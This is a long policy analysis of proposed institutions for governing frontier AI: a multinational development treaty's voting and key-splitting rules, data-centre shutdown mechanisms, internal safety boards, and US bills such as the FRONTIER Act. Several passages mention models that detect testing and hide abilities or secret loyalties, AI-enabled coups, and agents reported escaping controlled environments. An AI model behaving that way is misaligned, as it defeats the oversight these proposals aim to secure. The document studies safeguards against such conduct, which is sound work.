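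His examples, the failed launch of the Healthcare.gov website and the tax authority's outdated software, support his doubts about officials writing software. But MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The point about location does apply, because MacAskill's treaty would choose sites partly for political reasons. The point about values applies even more strongly, because people who disliked a monopoly's model would have no other frontier model to use.

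Speed also matters because an inefficient joint project could lose its lead, and with it the ability to pause. Without that risk, a project whose purpose was control might tolerate some waste.

### A ban on the most dangerous work only

Many proposals, including Miotti's for a single world facility, would forbid everyone else from training any AI above a set amount of compute. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a smaller monopoly, covering only training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research or chip design. He worries most about this ability because it could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

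Governments could require permission for every large training run and grant it to trusted companies that accept oversight. Or, without requiring permits, they could make it illegal to train a large model that meaningfully improves automated AI research. MacAskill considers permits more restrictive but less risky than a ban alone. Under either system, inspectors could test a model at intervals during training or work inside the company. He thinks this is feasible because few companies could afford such large runs, and those companies could still make large profits from other kinds of AI.

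He would also have governments pay for capabilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could do this without a public body having to build frontier AI, by offering grants or prizes, or by promising in advance to buy a system that reached a certain standard.

The rule's weak point is the boundary between permitted and forbidden abilities. A model that writes excellent software for banks can probably also write software for AI experiments. MacAskill admits that regulators might overlook some dangerous abilities, and that customers might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which courts enforce without a complete definition of fraud. But courts usually act after the fraud, and a government might not have time to wait if a system could speed up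 its own development.

The case for public development is therefore strongest if progress becomes very fast and no regulator can make competing companies slow down. If companies can make their systems safe at an ordinary pace, or regulators can enforce a narrow ban, a public developer adds a new concentration of power without solving any problem that companies or regulators couldn't. Governments don't know which of these situations they will face, so it is worth working out the limits on a joint project before anyone starts one.

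### What the draft treaty would set up

MacAskill's project has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. He leaves Taiwan out of this group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Other countries could become members, and very large companies could buy shares.

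Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment. The project would also reserve 10% of its equity for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. It would divide half of that 10% equally among these countries and the other half in proportion to population.

Suppose the project makes a profit of $500 billion a year, and 180 countries with 7.5 billion people are in good standing. The reserved 10% is worth $50 billion. Half of that is split equally among the countries, giving each about $139 million, and the other half is split by population, giving $3.33 per person. A country of 100,000 people would receive about $1,390 per person in total, and a country of 1.4 billion about $3.43. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would receive $260 billion.

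Countries in good standing could also buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. The rest would lose all AI-related trade. This would give weaker countries a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also make control over who is in good standing extremely valuable.

The project would also regulate its competitors. Members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, and would have to show that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project's shareholders would profit when it refused a promising rival, a conflict of interest that Intelsat had in a milder form. A separate inspectorate could issue the permits and apply the same safety rules to the project.

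### Who can outvote the United States

Forethought's outline gives the United States 52% of the equity and the eight "other founding members" 15%. The 15% must be their combined share, because 15% each would come to 120%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are allocated by equity, so the United States could make most decisions alone. But major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging who is in good standing and amending the treaty.

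If governments bought the whole 23%, every share would carry a vote. The United States would need another 14.67 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight other founders together have 15 points, which is just enough if all of them agree. No group of countries could pass anything against the United States, since all the others combined would have only 48%.

The result changes if companies buy the shares, because companies would get profits but no votes. Assume that companies buy the whole 23%, that the project counts only shares with voting rights, and that the 10% for countries in good standing does carry votes. The United States then has

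52 / 77 = 67.5%,

which is more than two-thirds.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | Do the 10% for countries in good standing carry votes? | Shares that vote | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Half governments, half companies | Yes | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

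If x% of the equity carries no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds alone when 52/(100 − x) ≥ 2/3, which means x is at least 22. Governments could therefore restore the check by buying slightly more than 1% of the project. But if votes depend on the shares already issued, the United States also has 52 out of 77 votes before the project sells anything. It could then choose the developer and set the AI's first values without anyone else's consent.

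The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix has only the two-thirds rule, so under these assumptions the other members would have no check on the United States, which could amend the treaty by itself. His main text also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need five partners whoever bought the shares, and any four founders could block a major decision. Anyone who turned the proposal into law would need to include this requirement in the treaty.

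The drafters could also fix the American share at 52% by counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total, or they could cap it, as Intelsat eventually did at 40%. But the founders may be less independent than their formal votes imply. All eight are American allies, and several rely on the United States for their defence, so a determined president might get five of them to agree to something they disliked.

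MacAskill says that many of his details are surely wrong, and no government has run a project under these rules. Arithmetic can reveal a gap in a voting system, but not whether a powerful member would obey the corrected system.

### Limits on use and loyalty

The project's stated aim is to build advanced AI that benefits everyone and to prevent "destructive or destabilising" uses of it. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home.

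These are too vague to work as purpose limits. A government could describe a cyberattack on a rival's data centre as a way to prevent a more destabilising use of AI. A stronger treaty would name the forbidden uses, such as offensive cyberattacks or tracking political opponents, and require the project to keep records that other members could inspect.

The treaty lists the promise about sovereignty among the benefits for countries in good standing, and countries that lose this status lose the benefits. Taken literally, this means two-thirds of the votes could remove a country's protection against attack. The promise should apply to every country, whether or not it is in good standing.

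In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why limits on use matter even in a democracy. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader, if someone has secretly built in such a loyalty, or if only a few people can use the most powerful ones. A joint project would put those systems in one place, so its members would need protection from the project's own leaders as well as from thieves.

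MacAskill would forbid AI that is loyal to any single country or person. The ban would go into the model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and changing it would be a major decision. The rule is sensible, but compliance is hard to check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and may hide their abilities or aims. A model with a secret loyalty could therefore pass every test and act on that loyalty later. Until testing methods improve, the members would also need to monitor training, with staff from several countries able to see the data and instructions developers use.

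### Splitting the weights

A ban on misuse is stronger if no single government can run the model. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. His proposal is conditional on the technology working. One way to split the key is Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method.

For example, if the secret key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it, each person can get one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a special arithmetic so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. The six-of-nine rule would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

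Unlike the voting rules, the scheme treats all founders equally. Six founders other than the United States could combine their parts and unlock the weights, even though the United States could outvote them on everything. American negotiators would probably demand that no group be able to unlock the weights without the United States. The other founders could accept this, since the United States would still need five of them.

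Secret sharing is mathematically well established, but it protects weights only in storage. Chips need usable weights while they run a model, which for a frontier model might be all day, and the government that controls the building could try to copy the weights then. Specialised hardware can make copying harder, but in a joint project it would have to withstand a national government with physical access to the machines.

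The problem is smaller for an inspectorate that only tests other people's models. It can run its tests on the developers' computers and keep no copies. If it needs a copy, the law could require it to record every use and delete the copy after the test.

### Data centres and shutdown rights

MacAskill would put half the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use if, for example, the United States tried to take over the project after AGI had been built. He thinks the United States might plausibly refuse this arrangement. If each leader could act alone, a single government could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel.

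Bostrom's version avoids that. Each participating country would have a cryptographic key and would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries, but no fewer, could stop the data centres by staying silent, because only three messages would remain. Raising the minimum would let fewer countries stop them.

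Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the data centres disconnected from outside networks as a basic security measure, which rules out a remote shutdown device. In her design, the president would order a halt through a designated person inside the project. The other founders could post their own officials at each site, but the host country's police could remove them. To allow remote shutdown, designers would have to let a signal in without giving hackers a route to the model weights.

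In a milder alternative, which Finnveden suggested to MacAskill, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The United States might accept this more easily, because no one else could disable its chips. That also makes it a weaker check, since an American government that seized the project could still use half the compute.

Bostrom would also keep some weights abroad to make a seizure by one of the members less rewarding, but each additional copy gives thieves another target.

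Chips with built-in controls might eventually reduce this problem by blocking forbidden work wherever they are. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the research organisation RAND thinks engineers could build such controls, though designing them and putting them into use might take years. On a more hopeful estimate, convincing prototypes would need about 18 months of focused effort. A project that started before such chips were ready would have to rely mainly on its members keeping their word.

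### Who can stop the project from inside

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Many of her safeguards would also suit an international project.

The main limit is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval before training a model at a new level of compute or using a powerful model for its own research. Her closest model for appointments is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. If major decisions required two-thirds of five members, four would have to agree, so one party could not make them alone, as it could with a simple majority.

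The board would vote at several points:

- before the first stage of training;
- after that stage, before developers refine the model;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems.

Each time, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. If they couldn't, the project would stop.

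Stopping a training run would be much easier than continuing one. A junior engineer who suspected immediate danger could have a designated colleague halt the run, and would then have to justify the decision, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could exploit such a right, which is one reason to require senior approval after the first pause.

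An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the rules and whether the rules worked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, because ordinary government auditors seldom have it. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and would have less reason to play down the risks because it would not manage them. Staff who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a panel, anonymously if they wished.

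She would also cap how much AI systems may speed up the project's research. If they made it 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. Without a cap, the board could approve each step without understanding it.

These safeguards deal mainly with accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover the concentration of power in her report, although she recommends preparing for a possible coup by people inside the project. The board would judge technical safety but have no say over how the government used a safe model against its rivals or its own citizens. Auditors who report only to the project's leaders would be little help if those leaders were the problem. An international project could let auditors from several countries report directly to their own governments and parliaments.

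The safeguards also depend on science that does not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and expects her rules to delay AGI as a result. She thinks the project should accept the delay. A government that created the project to beat China might prefer to weaken the rules.

### When the founding agreement ends

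MacAskill's treaty is interim. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they disagreed about whether AGI had been developed, a committee of experts would decide.

The deadline has two weaknesses. Members who benefited from the interim rules could argue that the system was not yet AGI, and because MacAskill's definition is demanding, they might be able to do so for a long time. The draft also does not specify what would happen if the deadline passed without an agreement. The interim rules might continue, which would suit the United States best. An expiry clause would work better if it named a default, such as a ban on new training runs until the members agreed. Ending the project would be more dangerous than such a ban, because somebody would still have the weights.

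Five years may also be too long, because by then the project may be too powerful for its members to enforce the deadline. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that such a project might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

The other founders' leverage is greatest at the beginning. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. They could withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten to build a rival project. Those threats may be much weaker once AGI can design its own machines and factories, so the other founders would need to secure their voting rights, their keys and the default rule before they handed over the chips.

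## What current bills and draft treaties would let the body do

Members of Congress published several plans for overseeing frontier AI in 2026, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would go further. None of these texts is in force, so they show what their drafters want but not what works. They do specify who could stop a developer, for how long and with whose money.

Two of the American texts come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, covers subjects from frontier safety to teacher training. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the safety rules and leaves out most of the rest. The House Science Committee's June text is the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with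 the short title AI Security and Innovation Act. Both June texts would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a basis in law.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose the most powerful body. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet department that would enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence and supervise all other advanced AI.

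| Text | Tasks | Money | Strongest power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Write minimum safety rules, collect reports, license private verifiers | Fees for the cost of registration only | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; court review of final orders; coverage thresholds can only rise |
| Great American AI Act draft | 27 duties, from licensing verifiers to promoting AI development | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | License and suspend verifiers; refer developers to the attorney general | Fees may not exceed costs; three-year expiry |
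| AI Security and Innovation Act | Measure risks, test models by agreement, support US leadership | $20 million a year for six years | None over developers | No power to regulate; five-year expiry |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Approve and monitor advanced AI, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities | No budget in the sponsors' summary | Refuse approval; supervise the destruction of a system | Expert board that can only advise |

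### Policing and promotion

The Great American AI Act draft would require the testing centre to reduce national security risks, but also to speed up the "secure innovation and adoption" of AI and keep the United States in the lead. Licensing the private verifiers who check frontier developers is 24th on its list of 27 duties. Others include listing occupations that need more trained workers and setting data standards for materials science. In Carrigan's comparison of federal agencies, those with mixed tasks scored worst, which is a reason to avoid this design even where the extra duties create no conflict of interest.

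The draft also has a research title, which would support test facilities, prize-like "grand challenges", better cooling for data centres, and a national research resource that gives scientists access to computing power. These programmes are in separate sections from the centre's duties. If other agencies ran them, this part of the draft would come close to the middle position.

The House Science Committee's bill also combines measuring risks with supporting American leadership, but the conflict is milder because the centre could not regulate anyone. Developers would submit their models voluntarily, and no government could use the information they shared to regulate the activity it concerned. This strict limit should encourage companies to be open with the centre, but an alarming test result could lead to no action.

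The centre's director would also be allowed to decide which evaluations to publish. The centre would test both American models and those of foreign adversaries, and a director with a duty to support American leadership would have some reason to publish the faults of a Chinese model and withhold similar faults in an American one. Requiring a public summary of every evaluation, with sensitive details removed, would largely solve this problem.

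The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a narrow mandate. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, keep a register of developers, receive accident reports and license verifiers. The under secretary would have no duty to promote AI. But the bill gives the office no research programme, even though its staff would have to judge the verifiers' technical methods. In 1974, by contrast, Congress gave the new nuclear regulator its own research office.

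### How the private verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.

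Developers in the "very large" tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organisation that the under secretary has licensed. The verifier assesses whether the company's promises are good enough, while the auditor checks only whether the company keeps them. The verifier may see unredacted records and must report to the company and the under secretary simultaneously at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on the company's response.

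The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Buchanan would leave that judgement to legislators, but the bill would give it to a private firm, subject to whatever rules the under secretary wrote. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

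The developer hires the verifier that judges it, so the verifier has the same problem as a regulator with two payers. Few companies would be in the top tier, and losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill bars developers from tying the annual auditor's pay to the result. For verifiers, it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary and requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent in practice.

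The bill does give verifiers one strong incentive to report problems in writing. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has assessed turns out not to have adequate safeguards, unless it had found the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer ignore it. But people harmed by a model could not sue the verifier unless they proved wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence would be almost the only thing keeping verifiers careful.

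### Fees that cover too little or too much

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers pay fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of registering them only. Suppose registration costs $600,000 a year, for two officials and a website, and ten companies qualify. Each would pay $60,000, and none of that money would be meant for reviewing safety assessments. The bill authorises no other funding. It also doesn't expressly let the office keep the fees, which federal law normally requires to go to the Treasury.

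The Great American AI Act draft is much more generous. Besides the $100 million a year, the centre's director could charge verifiers and large developers enough to recover the centre's costs. The director could spend these fees on any of the centre's 27 duties without a further vote in Congress, so developers would be paying to promote their industry as well as to police it.

The cap on these fees could also let the centre's budget grow every year, because the draft does not subtract the appropriation from the costs that fees may recover. Suppose the centre receives $100 million a year from Congress and spends it all in the first year. It may then collect $100 million in fees, which gives it $200 million to spend in the second year. If it spends all of that, it may collect $200 million in fees and have $300 million in the third. The director must set reasonable fees through a public rulemaking,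 and a court might well reject fees like these. But Congress could prevent the problem by limiting fees to the costs that the appropriation does not cover.

Fines raise less concern because the attorney general, not the under secretary, would sue for penalties under the FRONTIER Act, and the office has no claim on the money. The bill also lets state attorneys general sue for some of the same penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, but does not specify who keeps the proceeds. If a state let its attorney general's office keep the money, that office would have the incentive that Baicker and Jacobson found among the police.

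The larger question for the Department of Artificial Intelligence is what would happen to a dissolved company's property. Companies that break the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. The sponsors' summary does not cover who would receive the company's data centres, patents and cash. If the department could keep even a small part, one successful case might pay for years of its work. The proceeds should go to creditors and the Treasury, and the department should have no right to keep or run the company's models.

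### How an emergency order would work

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act belongs to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must consult the under secretary first but may overrule the advice. An order can be narrow, for example blocking one kind of use or one group of customers. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't escape the order by retraining the model and renaming it.

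Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, after only a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, but may choose the official who runs the hearing.

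The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, in this case until 14 July, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the current facts. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

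The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case as fast as it can. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court may overturn the order only if it is unlawful, or unreasonable enough to count as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges generally defer to officials under this standard, especially on technical questions.

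Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, so an order that the secretary lets lapse never gets ordinary review. A developer with sales of $70 billion a year, like the larger one in the earlier hypothetical, could lose about $8.6 billion in 45 days without a judge ever examining the evidence. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits the abuse to one long interruption at a time.

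The delay is defensible, because a court that suspended the order on the first day could let the disaster happen. But the bill could let a court decide afterwards whether a lapsed order had been justified. That would not slow the response to an emergency, and it would discourage a secretary from using the power to punish a company.

Another clause would make Section 8 of the bill the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any other such restriction in court. This would stop the White House from citing an emergency to halt a model through informal pressure, with no deadline or written reasons. It would not stop a president who gave a different reason, such as the terms of a government contract.

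Congress would also receive a copy of each order within three days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed. Of the American texts, this one has the most detailed limits on an emergency power.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The under secretary may raise the thresholds that decide which models and developers the law covers, but may not lower them. This protects smaller developers from mission creep. However, at the rate of improvement in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. Newcomers could then build models as dangerous as today's without coming under the law, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

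The bill tells the under secretary to take such advances into account, but this makes little sense if the under secretary can only raise the threshold, when such advances call for lowering it. Congress could allow reductions that take effect only after both houses approve them. Legislators would then keep the decision and have a regular occasion to make it.

The spending tiers also have a gap, because a company counts as large only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A company that spent $5 billion on training over three years but sold almost nothing would not have to register, publish a safety framework or submit to an audit. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but might know very little about its work before something went wrong.

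The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A verifier therefore would not have to assess what could happen if the army or an intelligence agency used a model lawfully, and the secretary could not stop a model on that ground. There is a case for this exclusion, since the Commerce Department lacks the expertise and standing to supervise the armed forces. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about AI-enabled coups by people who already hold power. The word "lawful" limits the exclusion only if someone outside the government can challenge its lawyers' opinion, and the bill does not give anyone that role.

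### Duties without staff or money

The FRONTIER Act creates its new office in one line of a list of definitions. Within 180 days, the under secretary must set minimum standards for safety frameworks, write the licensing rules for verifiers, define which changes to a model or framework count as major, and open confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks. The bill authorises no appropriation and gives no special power to hire technical experts. The earlier Great American AI Act draft included both, and would have let the centre pay specialists up to the vice president's salary.

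Supporters of the bill have some reasonable answers. Congress often creates a duty in one law and pays for it in another. Even the $100 million in the earlier draft was only an authorisation, which lets a later Congress vote the money but does not provide it. The secretary could also lend the office staff from elsewhere in the department, and private verifiers, paid by developers, would do the most expensive technical work.

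Under the bill, nobody could become a verifier until the office had written the rules and issued licences. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence, so if the office took two years to issue it, they could go three years without an outside assessment. Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If the federal office did not act, developers could therefore face less supervision than they would without the bill.

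Read literally, one provision would instead forbid the whole industry's work if there were no under secretary. A year after the bill becomes law, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement with the under secretary and paying the fee. A court would probably avoid that result, but the drafters could prevent it by letting developers file with the secretary until an under secretary takes office.

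The superintelligence bill would pause advanced development until the new department was running and had issued its rules. This deliberately puts the burden of any delay on developers, so they would want the department to have enough staff. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by hiring nobody. Officials do sometimes decline to run an agency that Congress has created, as Russell Vought did when he decided not to draw the consumer bureau's funding. An administration that wanted fast development could end the pause early by issuing weak rules.

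A better default might fall between these two, letting existing models stay on sale while the office is set up but requiring an independent test before any much larger training run. Developers would then have a reason to want a working office, and a president could not stop the whole industry just by leaving a post empty.

### A department with wide discretion

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before public release. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. It would have the powers of a very strong inspectorate and no duty to build or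 promote AI.

The risk of overreach comes mainly from the definitions. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. An official could argue that models already on sale meet that description. The sponsors' later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a much stricter standard, describing a system that exceeds people across most domains. The choice of definition could determine whether the law bans existing products or only dangerous future systems.

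The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Inspectors can test whether a system helps with weapons, but deception is much broader, since almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. A department that disliked a company could find this characteristic in nearly anything the company sold, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

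Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' fears and praised them for confronting the danger, but he called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The sponsors' best reply is that without the bill, dangerous decisions would be left to companies. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. The department could also supervise a company as it removes a dangerous ability from a model, so the company might be able to repair the model instead of losing it. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for his employer, also endorsed the bill, according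 to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These replies justify a strong power to stop companies, but not vague definitions. The drafters could limit "deception" to a system that misleads its own developers in order to escape their control, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's wording for reportable incidents. They could also let the department suspend a system at once but require a court's consent to destroy it, because a mistaken suspension wastes time and money, while destroying every copy of a model is irreversible.

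Supervising destruction would also give officials access to the most dangerous systems, because they would have to find every copy of the weights and confirm that the company had erased it. The law should therefore forbid them to copy or run the system except for a specified test, and should require a second agency to witness the work. If Congress also passed Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the government would own half of each company whose work the department had paused, and the public fund would lose money each time the department extended a pause.

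### A treaty to stop, and an older plan to build

An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances worldwide while letting people keep using current, safe AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

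Their draft relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, with inspectors tracking AI chips to check compliance. The ban's limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and GPT-4's training run would have exceeded that limit twentyfold. A limit this low leaves a wide safety margin in case training methods become more efficient, but inspectors would have to watch far more computers than those in the few giant data centres that can train a frontier model today.

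The international body in this plan would have a narrow mandate. It would not need to build AI, sell it or share out profits, so its officials would have no commercial reason to be lenient. But a government that gained control of the inspectorate could learn a great deal about its rivals' economies and armed forces.

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development can proceed without the risks they describe. Setting a condition instead of a date makes sense if nobody knows how long the safety research will take. But whether the condition has been met is a matter of judgement, and cautious governments could always find some remaining risk while impatient ones could declare the problem solved. An expiry clause would force a decision, but it would be dangerous if it let the halt lapse just because the members disagreed. The members could instead review the evidence every few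 years and keep the halt in place unless a large majority, including the United States and China, voted to relax it.

Under an earlier plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the treaty body would build advanced AI itself. Miotti and two co-authors proposed it in 2023. MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and its members would share the benefits. MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar body but would let companies continue less dangerous work. MAGIC's advantage over the MIRI draft is that researchers could keep studying advanced systems in one secure place, and countries would have something to gain by joining. But members would have to trust whoever ran the facility, and would have nothing comparable of their own if that trust was misplaced.

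The MIRI draft avoids that concentration of power, but it would also mean giving up, perhaps for decades, whatever good the banned systems could have done. The treaty's members would also need a plan for when the halt ended, because somebody would then build those systems. If the members had not agreed by then on who should build them, the race would start again with faster chips and better methods.

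### After the November elections

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed none of the four American bills. All four will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects of the more demanding proposals. The Los Angeles Times had reported in September that the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

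Even with a new majority, the main obstacle is a possible veto by President Trump, who has resisted wider federal oversight. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, far more votes than Democrats can supply alone, which favours bills with support in both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so it is a more likely starting point than a new cabinet department.

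Legislators may also disagree about whether the body should answer to the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce appoints the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The secretary also has a general duty to promote American business. Sunstein's independent commission of about five members would be less subject to White House control, but five people may take longer to decide in an emergency than one secretary would.

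Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary issue the 45-day order alone but requiring a majority of the commission to turn it into a 90-day order or renew it. One official could then act within hours, but could not keep a model off the market for months without persuading commissioners, not all of whom the president had chosen.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put off the choice of institution. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act would require a detailed recommendation to Congress within 360 days on how to oversee advanced AI. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the options include a new agency and nationalisation. A year of study could produce a better design, but Congress would still have to turn the recommendation into law.

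## What existing AI bodies do, and what experts and the public want

Several governments already have offices that work on frontier AI. Britain and the United States test models that developers agree to share, the European Union can fine developers, and a few American states require reports. None of these bodies builds frontier AI, and the oldest was set up only in 2023. Their record covers only weak or very young inspectorates, so it cannot show how officials would behave with stronger powers.

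| Body | Main work | Who pays | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing, safety research, grants | The government, with partners for some grants | None |
| US testing centre | Testing, guidance, defending American interests abroad | The federal government | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, promoting AI | The EU budget | Fines, demands for information, restrictions on a model |
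| New York's new office | Registering developers, receiving incident reports | Large developers | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| California's agencies | Receiving incident reports, planning public compute | The state | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating agencies, recommending policy | Apparently existing agencies | None of its own |

### Testing by consent in Britain

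The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of what is now its science and technology department. Parliament has never given it legal powers, so developers choose whether to let it test their models.

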